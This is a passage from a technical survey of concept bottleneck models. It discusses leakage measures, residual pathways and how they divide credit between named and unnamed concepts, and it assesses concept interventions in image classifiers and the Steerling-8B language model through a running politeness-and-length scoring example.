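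*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as exactly this surplus, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concept values allow. Here it is at least 15 points. The subtraction can miss leakage if the model also scores its concepts inaccurately, because the lost accuracy offsets the gain. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead calculates leakage for each concept as

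(I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)) / H(Y)

where c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the label. Negative results count as zero. A value of 0.05 means that the score contains extra information worth 5% of the uncertainty about the label.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM has almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

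Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as necessary for a usable model. With 22 concepts for bird photographs, a model that also had 500 unnamed activations was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for one without leakage. On this view, a partial explanation of an accurate model is worth more than one of an inaccurate model. That is a reasonable case for building the leaky model, but the 73.3% is weak evidence of how complete the 22 concepts are. The 47.6% is the better guide, because the other 26 points come from information that the concepts don't name.

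### Adding concepts when the score is low

Leakage and stand-ins raise completeness scores, so a low score is good evidence that something is missing, provided the decoder is well trained. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft scores predict the label much better than hard ones, the concept list may be unsuited to the task or need finer concepts.

An analyst can add concepts that the list omits. *AnyBottle* (2026) does this for image classifiers in rounds, looking for new concepts where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from those of the network it imitates. The early rounds fill large gaps, and later ones improve accuracy less and less. On three of the six datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the bottleneck's final accuracy. A high score from such a short list is more convincing than one from hundreds of concepts, since small sets of random words score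 poorly.

If the goal is accuracy, it makes sense to stop adding concepts when the gains become small, but this can leave the weights badly wrong. When politeness and length have a correlation of 0.9, adding length to the explanation of the response scorer raises the share of explained variance by only 14 points, to 100%, but it lowers the weight on politeness from 1.1 to its true value of 0.2. Length is also harder to find in this case. Its correlation with the part of the output that politeness doesn't explain is only 0.44, compared with 0.8 when politeness and length have a correlation of 0.6. The unexplained part of the output therefore gives a weaker clue to the missing concept as the misattribution grows.

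## How does a residual pathway divide credit between named and unnamed information?

Instead of searching for the missing concepts, a designer can let the model use information that nobody has named. A residual pathway carries this information from the input to the output, alongside the concept scores. In the simplest designs, the model adds two parts:

output = h(c) + r(x)

Here c stands for the concept scores and h for the readable part, usually one weight per concept. The pathway r is a second predictor that uses the whole input x or a network's activations. Since x contains all the information in c, either h or r can account for a named concept's influence. An explanation lists only the weights in h, so it depends on how training divided that influence between h and r.

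### Concepts first, then the remainder

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert a trained image classifier into a concept bottleneck model. They first learn a direction in the classifier's activations for each concept, as in TCAV, and score each image along those directions. They then train a linear model h to predict the label from the scores. Finally, they freeze h and train a second linear model r on the full activations to correct h's errors.

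Adding a residual pathway recovers most of the accuracy lost by predicting from concepts alone. On photographs of 100 kinds of objects and animals, the original model was 70.1% accurate, a model using only 170 concepts was 52.0% accurate, and adding the pathway raised this to 68.0%. For skin lesions, eight dermatology concepts alone gave almost the same accuracy as the original model, so there was little left for the pathway to recover.

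Because h is already frozen, the concept weights are the same with or without the pathway, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ. In the response scorer, 0.2 × politeness + 1.0 × length, politeness and length have a correlation of 0.6. Fitting politeness first gives it a weight of 0.8, and the pathway then learns the remainder, length − 0.6 × politeness, as MCCE's pseudo-concept did. The two parts add up to the exact score, and politeness has the correct net effect of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. But a reader of the explanation can't see the −0.6, because it is inside the pathway.

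The hidden term matters if someone edits the model. Suppose a designer decides that politeness shouldn't count and sets its weight to zero. The model now computes length − 0.6 × politeness, so it penalises politeness.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried such edits on classifiers with misleading associations, such as one whose training photographs of tables all included dogs. Setting the misleading concept's weight to zero and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy on new photographs by an average of 9.3 percentage points without a pathway, but by only 5.8 points with one. They suggest that the pathway still contained information about the deleted concept. When 30 people chose which concepts to delete in a separate study, the gains were nearly equal (9.9 and 9.4 points), so the pathway doesn't always interfere this much.

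They also checked whether the pathway overrides the concepts. On two sets of everyday photographs, it mostly changed predictions where the concept part had low confidence, and it corrected mistakes. These corrections improve accuracy, but the fact that a pathway rarely changes predictions is no evidence that the weights are right. At a correlation of 0.9 between politeness and length, for example, the pathway would have little left to add, yet the weight on politeness would be 1.1.

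### Training both parts together

If training fits both parts at once, the model has the form

score = w × politeness + r

For any w, a pathway that can carry both politeness and length can make this exact by computing length + (0.2 − w) × politeness. Here are four of the infinitely many solutions:

| Weight on politeness | Pathway's output | Pathway's correlation with politeness | Pathway's variance |
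|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | length + 0.2 × politeness | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | length | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | length − 0.6 × politeness | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.4 | length − 1.2 × politeness | −0.6 | 1.00 |

For any given response, all four models produce the same score, so more data of any kind can't distinguish between them. The weight has a single value only if something restricts the pathway. If the pathway can carry length but not politeness, its output must be a multiple of length, and the only exact solution is the true one, with weights of 0.2 for politeness and 1.0 for length.

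Without a restriction, the solution depends on details of training that are unrelated to which information deserves credit. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a version of the post-hoc design in which a single output layer receives both the concept scores and all the activations. Suppose the response scorer's only activations are politeness and length, and gradient descent trains such a layer with a squared-error loss, starting from zero weights. The layer receives politeness twice, as a concept score and as an activation, and training splits its true weight of 0.2 equally between them. The explanation would then give politeness a weight of only 0.1. A different starting point could produce any of the other solutions.

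Mahinpei and colleagues tried joint training in their test with three independent properties, where the answer is yes if at least two are present. They gave the bottleneck two named units and one free unit, hoping the free unit would learn the missing property. Over repeated runs, the free unit's area under the curve (AUC) for that property was 0.4 ± 0.4, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is an uninformative one. They conclude that the free unit doesn't reliably learn the missing property.

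That result is less clear than it looks, because the wide spread in AUC may mean that some runs learned the missing property in reverse. A free unit has no label to fix its direction, so it can rank the inputs almost perfectly but backwards, which gives an AUC near 0. The other findings are clearer. The named units still carried information about properties other than their own, and the free unit sometimes carried information about the named properties. The last step also gave one named property more importance than it really had. Leakage can explain this error, but correlations in the data can't, because the three properties were independent.

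Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, prevent leakage through the named concepts. Their last step accepts only yes-or-no concept values and learns from the true labels. The free units, z, are also yes-or-no, and training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)]

The first term rewards accurate concepts, and the second rewards accurate answers, averaged over the values of z that are likely for the input under the model. Neither term prevents z from repeating information in c, so they don't determine how credit is divided between the two.

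This design can also make predictions without the pathway. A small extra network estimates z from the concepts, and the model uses the estimate in place of the real z. If the response scorer had a politeness weight of 0.2 and a free unit that had learned length, the estimate would be 0.6 × politeness, and the output would be 0.2 × politeness + 0.6 × politeness, or 0.8 × politeness. Politeness therefore has an effect of 0.2 in this model if the pathway stays fixed and 0.8 if the estimate replaces it.

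Havasi and colleagues use the two kinds of prediction to estimate a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x). This is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. It counts any information that politeness and length share as coming from politeness.

### Keeping the pathway separate from the concepts

A pathway that repeats the named concepts makes them dispensable. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tried to prevent this in models of the form f(g(x), r(x)), where g predicts the concepts, r is the pathway and f combines them. They compared three methods:

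- A correlation penalty adds the squared covariances between concepts and pathway units to the training loss.
- Whitening transforms the concepts and pathway units together so that they become uncorrelated.
- A mutual-information penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the concepts and the pathway, including curved relationships that a correlation misses.

For the response scorer, the covariance between politeness and the pathway's output is 0.8 − w. Setting this to zero gives w = 0.8, the same value that fitting politeness first gives. If politeness and length are jointly normal, requiring the pathway's output to be fully independent of politeness also gives w = 0.8.

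Whitening is an exception because it changes the concept scores too. Fully whitening politeness and length would give the politeness unit a weight of 0.51, but the unit would then measure politeness minus some length.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest limiting the pathway explicitly, since it may dominate when the concepts are inadequate. One way is to penalise the variance of its output:

average squared error + λ × variance of r

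For a given w, the best pathway is the remainder, score − w × politeness, divided by 1 + λ. The total loss is then λ / (1 + λ) times the variance of that remainder, which equals

(w − 0.8)² + 0.64

This is smallest at w = 0.8 for any positive λ. Fitting politeness first minimises the same variance, so both rules give the same weight. If the pathway can carry only length, a penalty with λ = 0.64 also halves the weight on length and raises the weight on politeness from 0.2 to 0.5.

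| Rule | Weight on politeness |
|---|---|
| Fit politeness first | 0.8 |
| Fit together, with a pathway uncorrelated with politeness | 0.8 |
| Fit together, with a penalty on the pathway's variance | 0.8 |
| Fit together, with a pathway that can carry only length | 0.2 |
| Fit together, with an unrestricted pathway | Undetermined |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the model reproduces the scorer perfectly. Restoring accuracy therefore doesn't correct the attribution. The first three rules assign as much of the output as possible to politeness, including the part of length's influence that politeness can predict. If the scorer ignored politeness, these rules would still give politeness a weight of 0.6.

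### What separation achieves in practice

Zabounidis and colleagues tested their methods on photographs of 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. One group is trees, for example, and its five classes are maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The 20 groups served as concepts, so even perfect concepts allow only 20% accuracy without a pathway. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones or with those of a random other image, and replaced the pathway's values with random ones. These are the accuracies, averaged over three runs:

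| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pathway | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Unrestricted pathway | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

Only the mutual-information penalty made the model rely heavily on its concepts. With the other methods, swapping in another image's concepts lowered accuracy by one point, so the pathway must have contained most of the information about the group. Oddly, supplying the true concepts still raised these models' accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Perhaps the true labels had more influence because they are all-or-nothing, whereas the concepts borrowed from other images were uncertain predictions.

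The correlation penalty may have had little effect partly because of its formula. As printed, it sums the covariances between concept i and pathway unit j only where i and j differ, so it would not penalize the first unit for copying the first concept, the second unit for copying the second, and so on.

The mutual-information penalty did not reduce accuracy here, but it did by three to five points on two versions of a bird dataset and on knee x-rays, compared with an unrestricted pathway. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026), a later paper covering five image datasets, reports more favorable results. It reports that using a mutual-information method to reduce the repeated information, which it calls "concept-residual overlap", makes models rely on their concepts again without losing accuracy.

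These experiments show that separation can keep the named concepts in use, but not that the concepts get the right amount of credit. With the 100 classes, the missing information is which of the five classes in its group an image belongs to. Every group has five equally common classes, so numbering them from one to five would encode this information independently of the group. Separation loses nothing here, and there is no shared influence to misattribute. Politeness and length do share influence, and a pathway independent of politeness can't carry length itself.

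### Why isolating length is hard

A pathway can contain no politeness and still be correlated with it, as a pathway for length would be. A statistical filter that removes everything related to politeness therefore also removes the part of length that causes the misattribution, as it did in MCCE. A designer who could build a pathway for length alone would already know that length was missing and could add it to the vocabulary.

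Reversing the order of fitting doesn't help either. An unrestricted pathway fitted first would explain everything and leave politeness with a weight of zero. Even a pathway that could carry only length would absorb some of politeness's influence, giving length a weight of 1.12 and leaving politeness with about 0.13.

A designer can use edited texts to restrict the pathway without naming length. The designer takes pairs of responses that differ only in politeness and requires the pathway to give both responses in each pair the same value. The pathway can then carry length, despite its correlation with politeness, but it can't respond to politeness itself. A joint fit then gives the correct weight of 0.2.

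This is only as accurate as the edits. If the editor adds 0.3 units of length for every unit of politeness, the pathway must stay constant under that combined change, so it learns length − 0.3 × politeness. The weight on politeness then becomes 0.5, the same error as in a direct estimate from those edits.

### The case for favouring named concepts

A rule that favours named concepts at least keeps them in use. An unrestricted model may ignore its concepts almost completely, and their weights would then explain little about its predictions. The rule also gives a definite answer, since two analysts who fit politeness first to the same data will both get 0.8, whereas two unrestricted fits could give any two numbers. Like the surrogate's weight, 0.8 is the right number for predicting scores without measuring length, but not for describing what the scorer rewards.

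The disputed credit can be large. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model with normally distributed concepts to divide a predictive signal into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and the relationship between them. A similar division of the response scorer's variance gives 0.04 for politeness, 1.00 for length and 0.24 for their correlation, for a total of 1.28. Fitting politeness first assigns it 0.64, which includes its own 0.04, all of the shared 0.24 and 0.36 of the variance that belongs to length alone.

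Espinosa Zarlenga offers evidence that a model with a large pathway can use its concepts much as a model without one does. The bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations was trained with an extra penalty for mistakes made when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared this model's five largest weights with those of a bottleneck that had no pathway. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 shared by two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, only 2.01 matched.

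Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the penalty works because using an available concept value is simpler than learning to encode it again elsewhere. The result shows that training can keep the named concepts important, even with 500 alternatives. But the bottleneck used for comparison lacks 90 of the dataset's usual 112 concepts, so its own weights probably include misattribution. It corresponds to the model that gives politeness a weight of 0.8 in the response scorer example. Agreement with this bottleneck isn't evidence that the weights are correct, and a list of the top five doesn't compare the sizes of the weights.

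In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the correlation between the concepts and the residual pathway. They argue that the pathway should be neither independent of the concepts nor a copy of them. For each input, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over concepts and pathway units, including how their uncertainties are related. When a person corrects a concept, the model also updates the related pathway units.

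For example, suppose such a model has learned length in its pathway and gives politeness the true weight of 0.2. If an error of one unit in its politeness score usually comes with an error of 0.6 in its length score, correcting politeness upwards by one unit also raises length by 0.6, and the output rises by 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This makes sense for repairing a prediction, because when one score is wrong, the other probably is too. But anyone who took the 0.8 as the effect of politeness alone would make the same mistake as before, even though the weight is correct.

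### What depends on linearity

The central problem is that an unrestricted pathway doesn't determine how credit is divided, whether or not the model is linear. Whatever h computes from the concepts, a sufficiently flexible r can supply the difference between h's output and the target.

Misattribution from fitting the concepts first doesn't depend on it either. With a squared-error loss and a flexible h, the fit gives each combination of concept scores the average output of the inputs that share it. If the predictor adds a named part a(c) to an omitted part b(u), then

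h(c) = a(c) + E[b(u) | c]

The second term is the average influence of the omitted concept u among inputs with those scores. In the linear case it is b2·d·c1, but here it can be any function of the scores. A curved h may therefore absorb more of u's influence than a linear one could.

Results about uncorrelated pathways depend more on linearity. If politeness follows a normal distribution with mean zero, it is uncorrelated with its square, so a pathway could satisfy a correlation penalty while carrying information about how extreme the politeness is. Mahinpei and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is less than 4. They tied one part of its internal representation to 1s and another to 2s, left other parts free to pick up 3s, and made all the parts uncorrelated. Each part still contained enough information to predict whether the digit was a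 1, a 2 or a 3.

A single weight is also inadequate if the concepts interact. If a scorer rewards length only in polite responses, the effect of politeness depends on length, so neither 0.2 nor 0.8 would describe it.

In a classifier, fitting the concepts first can give them the wrong weight even when the omitted concept is uncorrelated with the named ones, because most classifiers turn a weighted sum into a probability through a curved function. Suppose the log-odds of a favourable verdict are 0.2 × politeness + 1.0 × length, and politeness and length are independent. A squared-error fit to the log-odds gives politeness a weight of exactly 0.2. A logistic regression of the verdicts on politeness alone gives it about 0.17, because averaging over different lengths flattens the curve.

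## Do predictions still depend on the named concepts once a residual pathway is added?

A model with a residual pathway can have sensible weights on its named concepts and still get nearly all of its predictions from the pathway. Researchers check for this by switching the pathway off and counting the predictions that change, or by correcting the concept scores and seeing whether the predictions improve.

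### Switching the pathway off

Debot and Marra, in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, run the same model in two modes. If c is the concept values and z is whatever the pathway carries, the modes are

default: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

bottleneck: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

The sums run over all values of c and z. In bottleneck mode, z no longer depends on the input, so predictions can differ between inputs only through the concepts. The simplest choice for p(z) is the distribution of z over the training data. When z is a long vector, Debot and Marra use the average vector instead. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs that get the same predicted label in both modes.

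Suppose a model labels a chatbot response "good" if w × politeness + r is above zero. Here r is the pathway's output, and the sum equals the response scorer's 0.2 × politeness + 1.0 × length. Switching the pathway off replaces r with its average, which is zero, so the label then depends only on whether the response is more polite than average. If politeness and length are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, the labels with the pathway on and off match for 75% of responses, so the SIS is 75%. It is the same whether w is the true weight of 0.2 or the inflated 0.8, because any positive weight gives the same labels once the pathway is off. At a correlation of 0.9, the SIS rises to 88%. A high SIS therefore shows that the concepts can reproduce the labels without the pathway, but not that their weights are right.

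Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a margin of error for the score:

P(|estimated SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The reported 95% confidence interval for an estimate of 60% from n = 1,000 test inputs is 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Setting the right side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so the interval is 55.7% to 64.3%. With a margin of 2 points, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of missing the true value is at most 90%. A 2-point margin at 95% confidence would take about 4,600 inputs.

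### Results across architectures

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two image datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive. The concepts, such as blond hair, don't fully determine these answers. In MNIST-Addition, the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the identities of those digits, which are enough to determine the sum.

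Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit sums, where a model with a flexible last step did not need the pathway. Part of the gap between these models and those trained to score well may come from the measurement. For the models trained only for accuracy, Debot and Marra replaced z with an average vector that a neural network may never have received as input in training, whereas the models trained to score well had learned a suitable replacement.

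To raise the score, they add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to how far apart the two modes' predicted probabilities are. Its effect on the digit sums depended on what each design could compute from the concepts alone:

| Design | What the pathway supplies | What the last step can compute with the pathway off | Digit sums with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | A vector | Any function of the concepts | Accurate without the pathway |
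| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | Any function of the concepts | Accurate without the pathway |
| Linear residual model | A vector | Weighted sums | Accurate or independent of the pathway, not both |
| Deep concept reasoner | A logic rule for each input | Weighted sums | Accurate or independent of the pathway, not both |
| Concept memory reasoner | A choice from a list of learned rules | Several rules combined | Accurate or independent of the pathway, until the researchers added rules from a decision tree |

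Debot and Marra show the penalty's effect on accuracy mostly as curves. The one loss in accuracy they state in numbers is small. On CelebA, the most accurate linear model was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% with it. But they picked both models for their accuracy, which favours a mild penalty, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. In the model without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" were on unnamed pathway units, whereas in the model with it, the large weights were on concepts such as grey hair.

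Such weights are easier to read, but the penalty doesn't make them correct. If the output is a number and the penalty is the squared difference between the two modes, the penalty equals the variance of the pathway's output. For the response scorer, penalising that variance gives politeness a weight of 0.8, as calculated earlier.

Randomly switching the pathway off during training also raised the score, but by less. Zabounidis and colleagues instead tried to remove everything related to the concepts from the pathway. Debot and Marra object that the pathway can still carry any amount of other information and dominate the prediction. In designs where the pathway selects a logic rule, removing concept information can also ruin accuracy, because if the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a pathway independent of them can only select rules at random.

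### When the concepts suffice but the last step is too simple

A low SIS doesn't always mean that a concept is missing. In one of Debot and Marra's examples, the answer is the XOR of two named concepts, which a linear last step can't compute from the concepts alone. The pathway can carry two combinations, "first but not second" and "second but not first", which the last step adds together to get the answer.

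Everything in this pathway comes from named concepts, but the model can't compute the XOR without it. If all four combinations of the concepts are equally common, a linear rule gets at most three of them right, so a model that computes the XOR perfectly can't have an SIS above 75%. A last step that can represent the XOR would help, but adding a concept from outside the list wouldn't.

The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues is 1 in this example because the concepts determine the answer. It would still be 1 if a linear last step gave every named concept a weight of zero and relied on a single pathway unit computed from the same information. A reader of those weights would learn nothing about how the concepts affect the answer. The two scores therefore measure different things, and an analyst needs both to tell a missing concept from an inadequate last step.

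### The share that passes through concepts in a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a text model from Guide Labs with a similar structure. To score each possible token (a word or part of a word), the model adds up contributions from over 33,000 named concepts, a set of unnamed "unknown" concepts, and a residual. Because the contributions add up exactly to the score, the developers can calculate what share comes from concepts. In their experiments, this share grew as they used more computing power for training.

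They also tried removing the residual, which raises the concepts' share to 100% by construction. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, fell from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. A 100% share would still overstate the role of the named concepts, since it includes the unknown ones.

### The case for leakage

Correcting concept scores is closer to how people would use these models. But Koh and colleagues warned that a correction may have little effect if the residual pathway also carries information about the concept.

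Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some leakage as necessary when the concept list is incomplete, argues that it need not stop corrections from working. Leakage, which here includes whatever passes through a residual pathway, is "benign" on this account if it meets two conditions. For a model with a separate pathway R, they are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

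C stands for the true concept values, Ĉ for the model's scores, and the subscript −i for all concepts except concept i. Sufficiency means that the pathway contains all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation means that a concept's own contribution is in its score, where it can be corrected, and is not duplicated in the pathway.

The proposed training method is the extra penalty mentioned earlier, for mistakes the model makes when every concept has its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that it encourages sufficiency, assuming that corrections leave the pathway alone and that the last step is flexible enough. The lowest loss the last step can achieve is then

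H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change the first term on the right, so reducing the loss means increasing the information the pathway adds. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, but there is no similar proof for it.

### Corrections with 112 concepts and with 22

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, first with the usual 112 concepts and then with the 22 in 7 of the 28 concept groups. With all 112, every leaky model became more accurate as its concepts were corrected, though some gained little. With 22, some designs barely responded to corrections, including a model with 500 unnamed units and a concept embedding model trained without random corrections. Others still responded well, including the same embedding model trained with random corrections.

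Adding the penalty restored the response to corrections in the models that had lost it. After several corrections, the model with 500 unnamed units was more accurate than a leak-free bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected, so it was combining the corrections with information from its pathway. Results were similar on other image datasets. However, the penalty can't help when a correction erases the leaked information. On an animal dataset with only nine concepts, some bottlenecks that stored extra information in the concept scores themselves became less accurate at first as corrections overwrote it.

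Corrections might be less useful in practice than they appear on the bird dataset. Every photograph of a species has the same concept values there, and each species has its own combination of the 112 concepts. Correcting a concept therefore supplies information about the species that may not be visible in the photograph. The gains from correction show that the model uses its concept scores, but a person with only the photograph couldn't always supply the same corrections.

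A model's response to corrections is also weak evidence that a score measures its concept. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, assigned 22 of its internal units to the 22 concepts, and trained it with the penalty, but did not train those units to predict the concepts. The network still became correctable, although its units ranked photographs by concept less accurately, with an average AUC of 81%, compared with 94% for the model with a pathway and ordinary concept training.

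### How a correct value can make a prediction worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that corrections can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like. Their construction is abstract but easy to apply to restaurant reviews.

Suppose a rating equals service + 3 × price, where service and price are each 1 if good and 0 if bad. The two are independent, and each is good half the time. Service is a named concept and price is omitted. The model gets service wrong in 5% of reviews. Its residual pathway records only whether the price matches the model's own service score, with 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The last step combines this with the service score to recover the price.

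Take a review with bad service and a good price, for which the true rating is 3, and suppose the model wrongly scores service as good:

| | Service score | Pathway | Recovered price | Predicted rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 0 (match) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| After the correction | 0 | 0 (match) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The correction fixes the service score but leaves the pathway's value at "match". That value was right only for the uncorrected score, so the last step now gets the price wrong. The squared error, averaged over all reviews, rises from 0.05 to 0.45.

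Localisation holds because the pathway alone reveals nothing about service. Sufficiency falls short by 0.29 bits out of 1 because someone who knew the true quality of service would still infer the wrong price from the pathway in 5% of reviews. The shortfall approaches zero as mistakes about service become rarer, but a large enough weight on price can still make the harm as large as we like.

The last part of the result is less alarming than it sounds, because a larger weight on price also increases the variance of the ratings. As a share of that variance, the harm in this construction is always less than four times the error rate for service, so it approaches zero as sufficiency becomes exact. The recommended training would also discourage this pathway, because a pathway that recorded price directly would make no mistakes after a correction.

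The disagreement is also narrower than it appears. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the later paper, had already written that benign leakage alone can't make a model correctable, because correctability also depends on the last step. The theorem adds a concrete mechanism and a reason to test what happens when people correct some concepts but not others.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

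The penalty applies to mistakes made when every concept is corrected and does not directly limit the loss when only some are. Few people would check 50 concepts for each input, so Verghese and colleagues measured the loss after each correction in a sequence. They call a correction harmful if it leaves the average loss higher than it was with no corrections.

The simulations used models with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 omitted ones. Without either intervention penalty, 84% of the possible orders for correcting the named concepts passed through a harmful state. When the answer depended more on omitted concepts, harm was greater after all five had been corrected and more of the orders were harmful, but the worst harm along the way didn't increase.

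They then drew 80 lists of 50 concepts, of varying completeness, from the 312 attributes in the bird dataset. Less complete lists were modestly associated with more harm on all three measures. A one standard deviation increase in incompleteness was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in the harm from correcting everything and 0.19 in the share of harmful orders.

To reduce harm along the way, they add a second penalty. During training, they pick a random set S of concepts that already have their true values and one further concept i, and penalise

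max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected)

This is zero unless the extra correction makes the prediction worse. The penalty can change the pathway and the last step but not the concept scores, so the model can't satisfy it by predicting the concepts differently. With both penalties, the results on 512 random orders of correction improved considerably:

| | Penalty with all concepts corrected | Both penalties |
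|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful step | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest average increase in loss along the way | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Accuracy before corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |

The percentages in the first row exaggerate the problem, because they count any increase in loss above 0.00000001. The second row is more informative. An increase of 0.0054 lowers the geometric mean of the probability that the model assigns to the correct species by about half a percent of its value. But all of these figures are averages over the test photographs, and a correction that helps on average can still spoil the prediction for an individual photograph.

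Low harm from corrections also isn't evidence that the model uses its concepts. If the last step ignored the concept scores, corrections would change nothing and so do no harm. In these bird models, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 without any penalty and lowered it by only 0.0019 with the first penalty. Espinosa Zarlenga found much larger benefits, probably in part because Verghese and colleagues used labels for individual photographs, which reveal less about the species than labels shared by the whole species. They also gave the penalty less weight.

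### Changing concepts in a language model

These correction experiments all use images. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed concept scores in Steerling-8B as it processed descriptions of patients who might need urgent care. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, the model detected 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers chose 20 concepts linked to that type of danger and set their scores to fixed values.

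| Change to 20 concepts | Missed cases fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Danger-related concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Danger-related concepts set to a high value typical of detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Turning the danger-related concepts off had almost the same effect as turning them up, and neither was better than turning off random concepts. The concepts' names were evidently a poor guide to the effect of changing them.

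Predictions still seem to depend on the concepts when a residual is present, since even random changes to the concepts flipped many answers. Some of those flips may be due to chance, because the model generated its baseline answers by random sampling. Running it again with no changes would show how many. The changes were also not corrections in the usual sense, because nobody had determined the true value of each concept. Basu and colleagues describe the vocabulary as medical, but Madsen and colleagues built it from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, so it may lack the distinctions that matter in triage.

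### Updating the pathway along with the concept

In the restaurant example, the correction did harm because the pathway still matched the old service score. The model that Marcou and colleagues designed, called Res-SCBM, updates the pathway too, using the joint normal distribution described earlier. That distribution covers the log-odds of the concepts and pathway units. Correcting all the concepts to c* changes the distribution of the pathway units to one with

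mean: μᵣ + Σᵣc Σcc⁻¹ (c* − μc)

covariance: Σᵣᵣ − Σᵣc Σcc⁻¹ Σcᵣ

Here μc and μᵣ are the predicted means for the concepts and the pathway, Σcc and Σᵣᵣ are their covariances, and Σᵣc is the covariance between the two. With one concept and one pathway unit, the unit moves by the size of the correction times their covariance, divided by the concept's variance, so it doesn't move if the covariance is zero. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite log-odds, so a correction to "present" sets the concept to the 95th percentile of its predicted probabilities in training, and a correction to "absent" sets it to the 5th.

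Such an update could in principle fix the restaurant example. When the price is good, changing the service score from good to bad should change the pathway from "match" to "mismatch". When the price is bad, the same change should move the pathway from "mismatch" to "match". A single covariance for all reviews would average out to zero, so the update would change nothing, but Marcou and colleagues let the covariance vary with the input.

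They tested the model on the bird photographs with 112 concepts and with 22, and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animals, with 85 concepts and with 9. These are the accuracies before any corrections:

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
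| Same joint design without a pathway | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given true concept values | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

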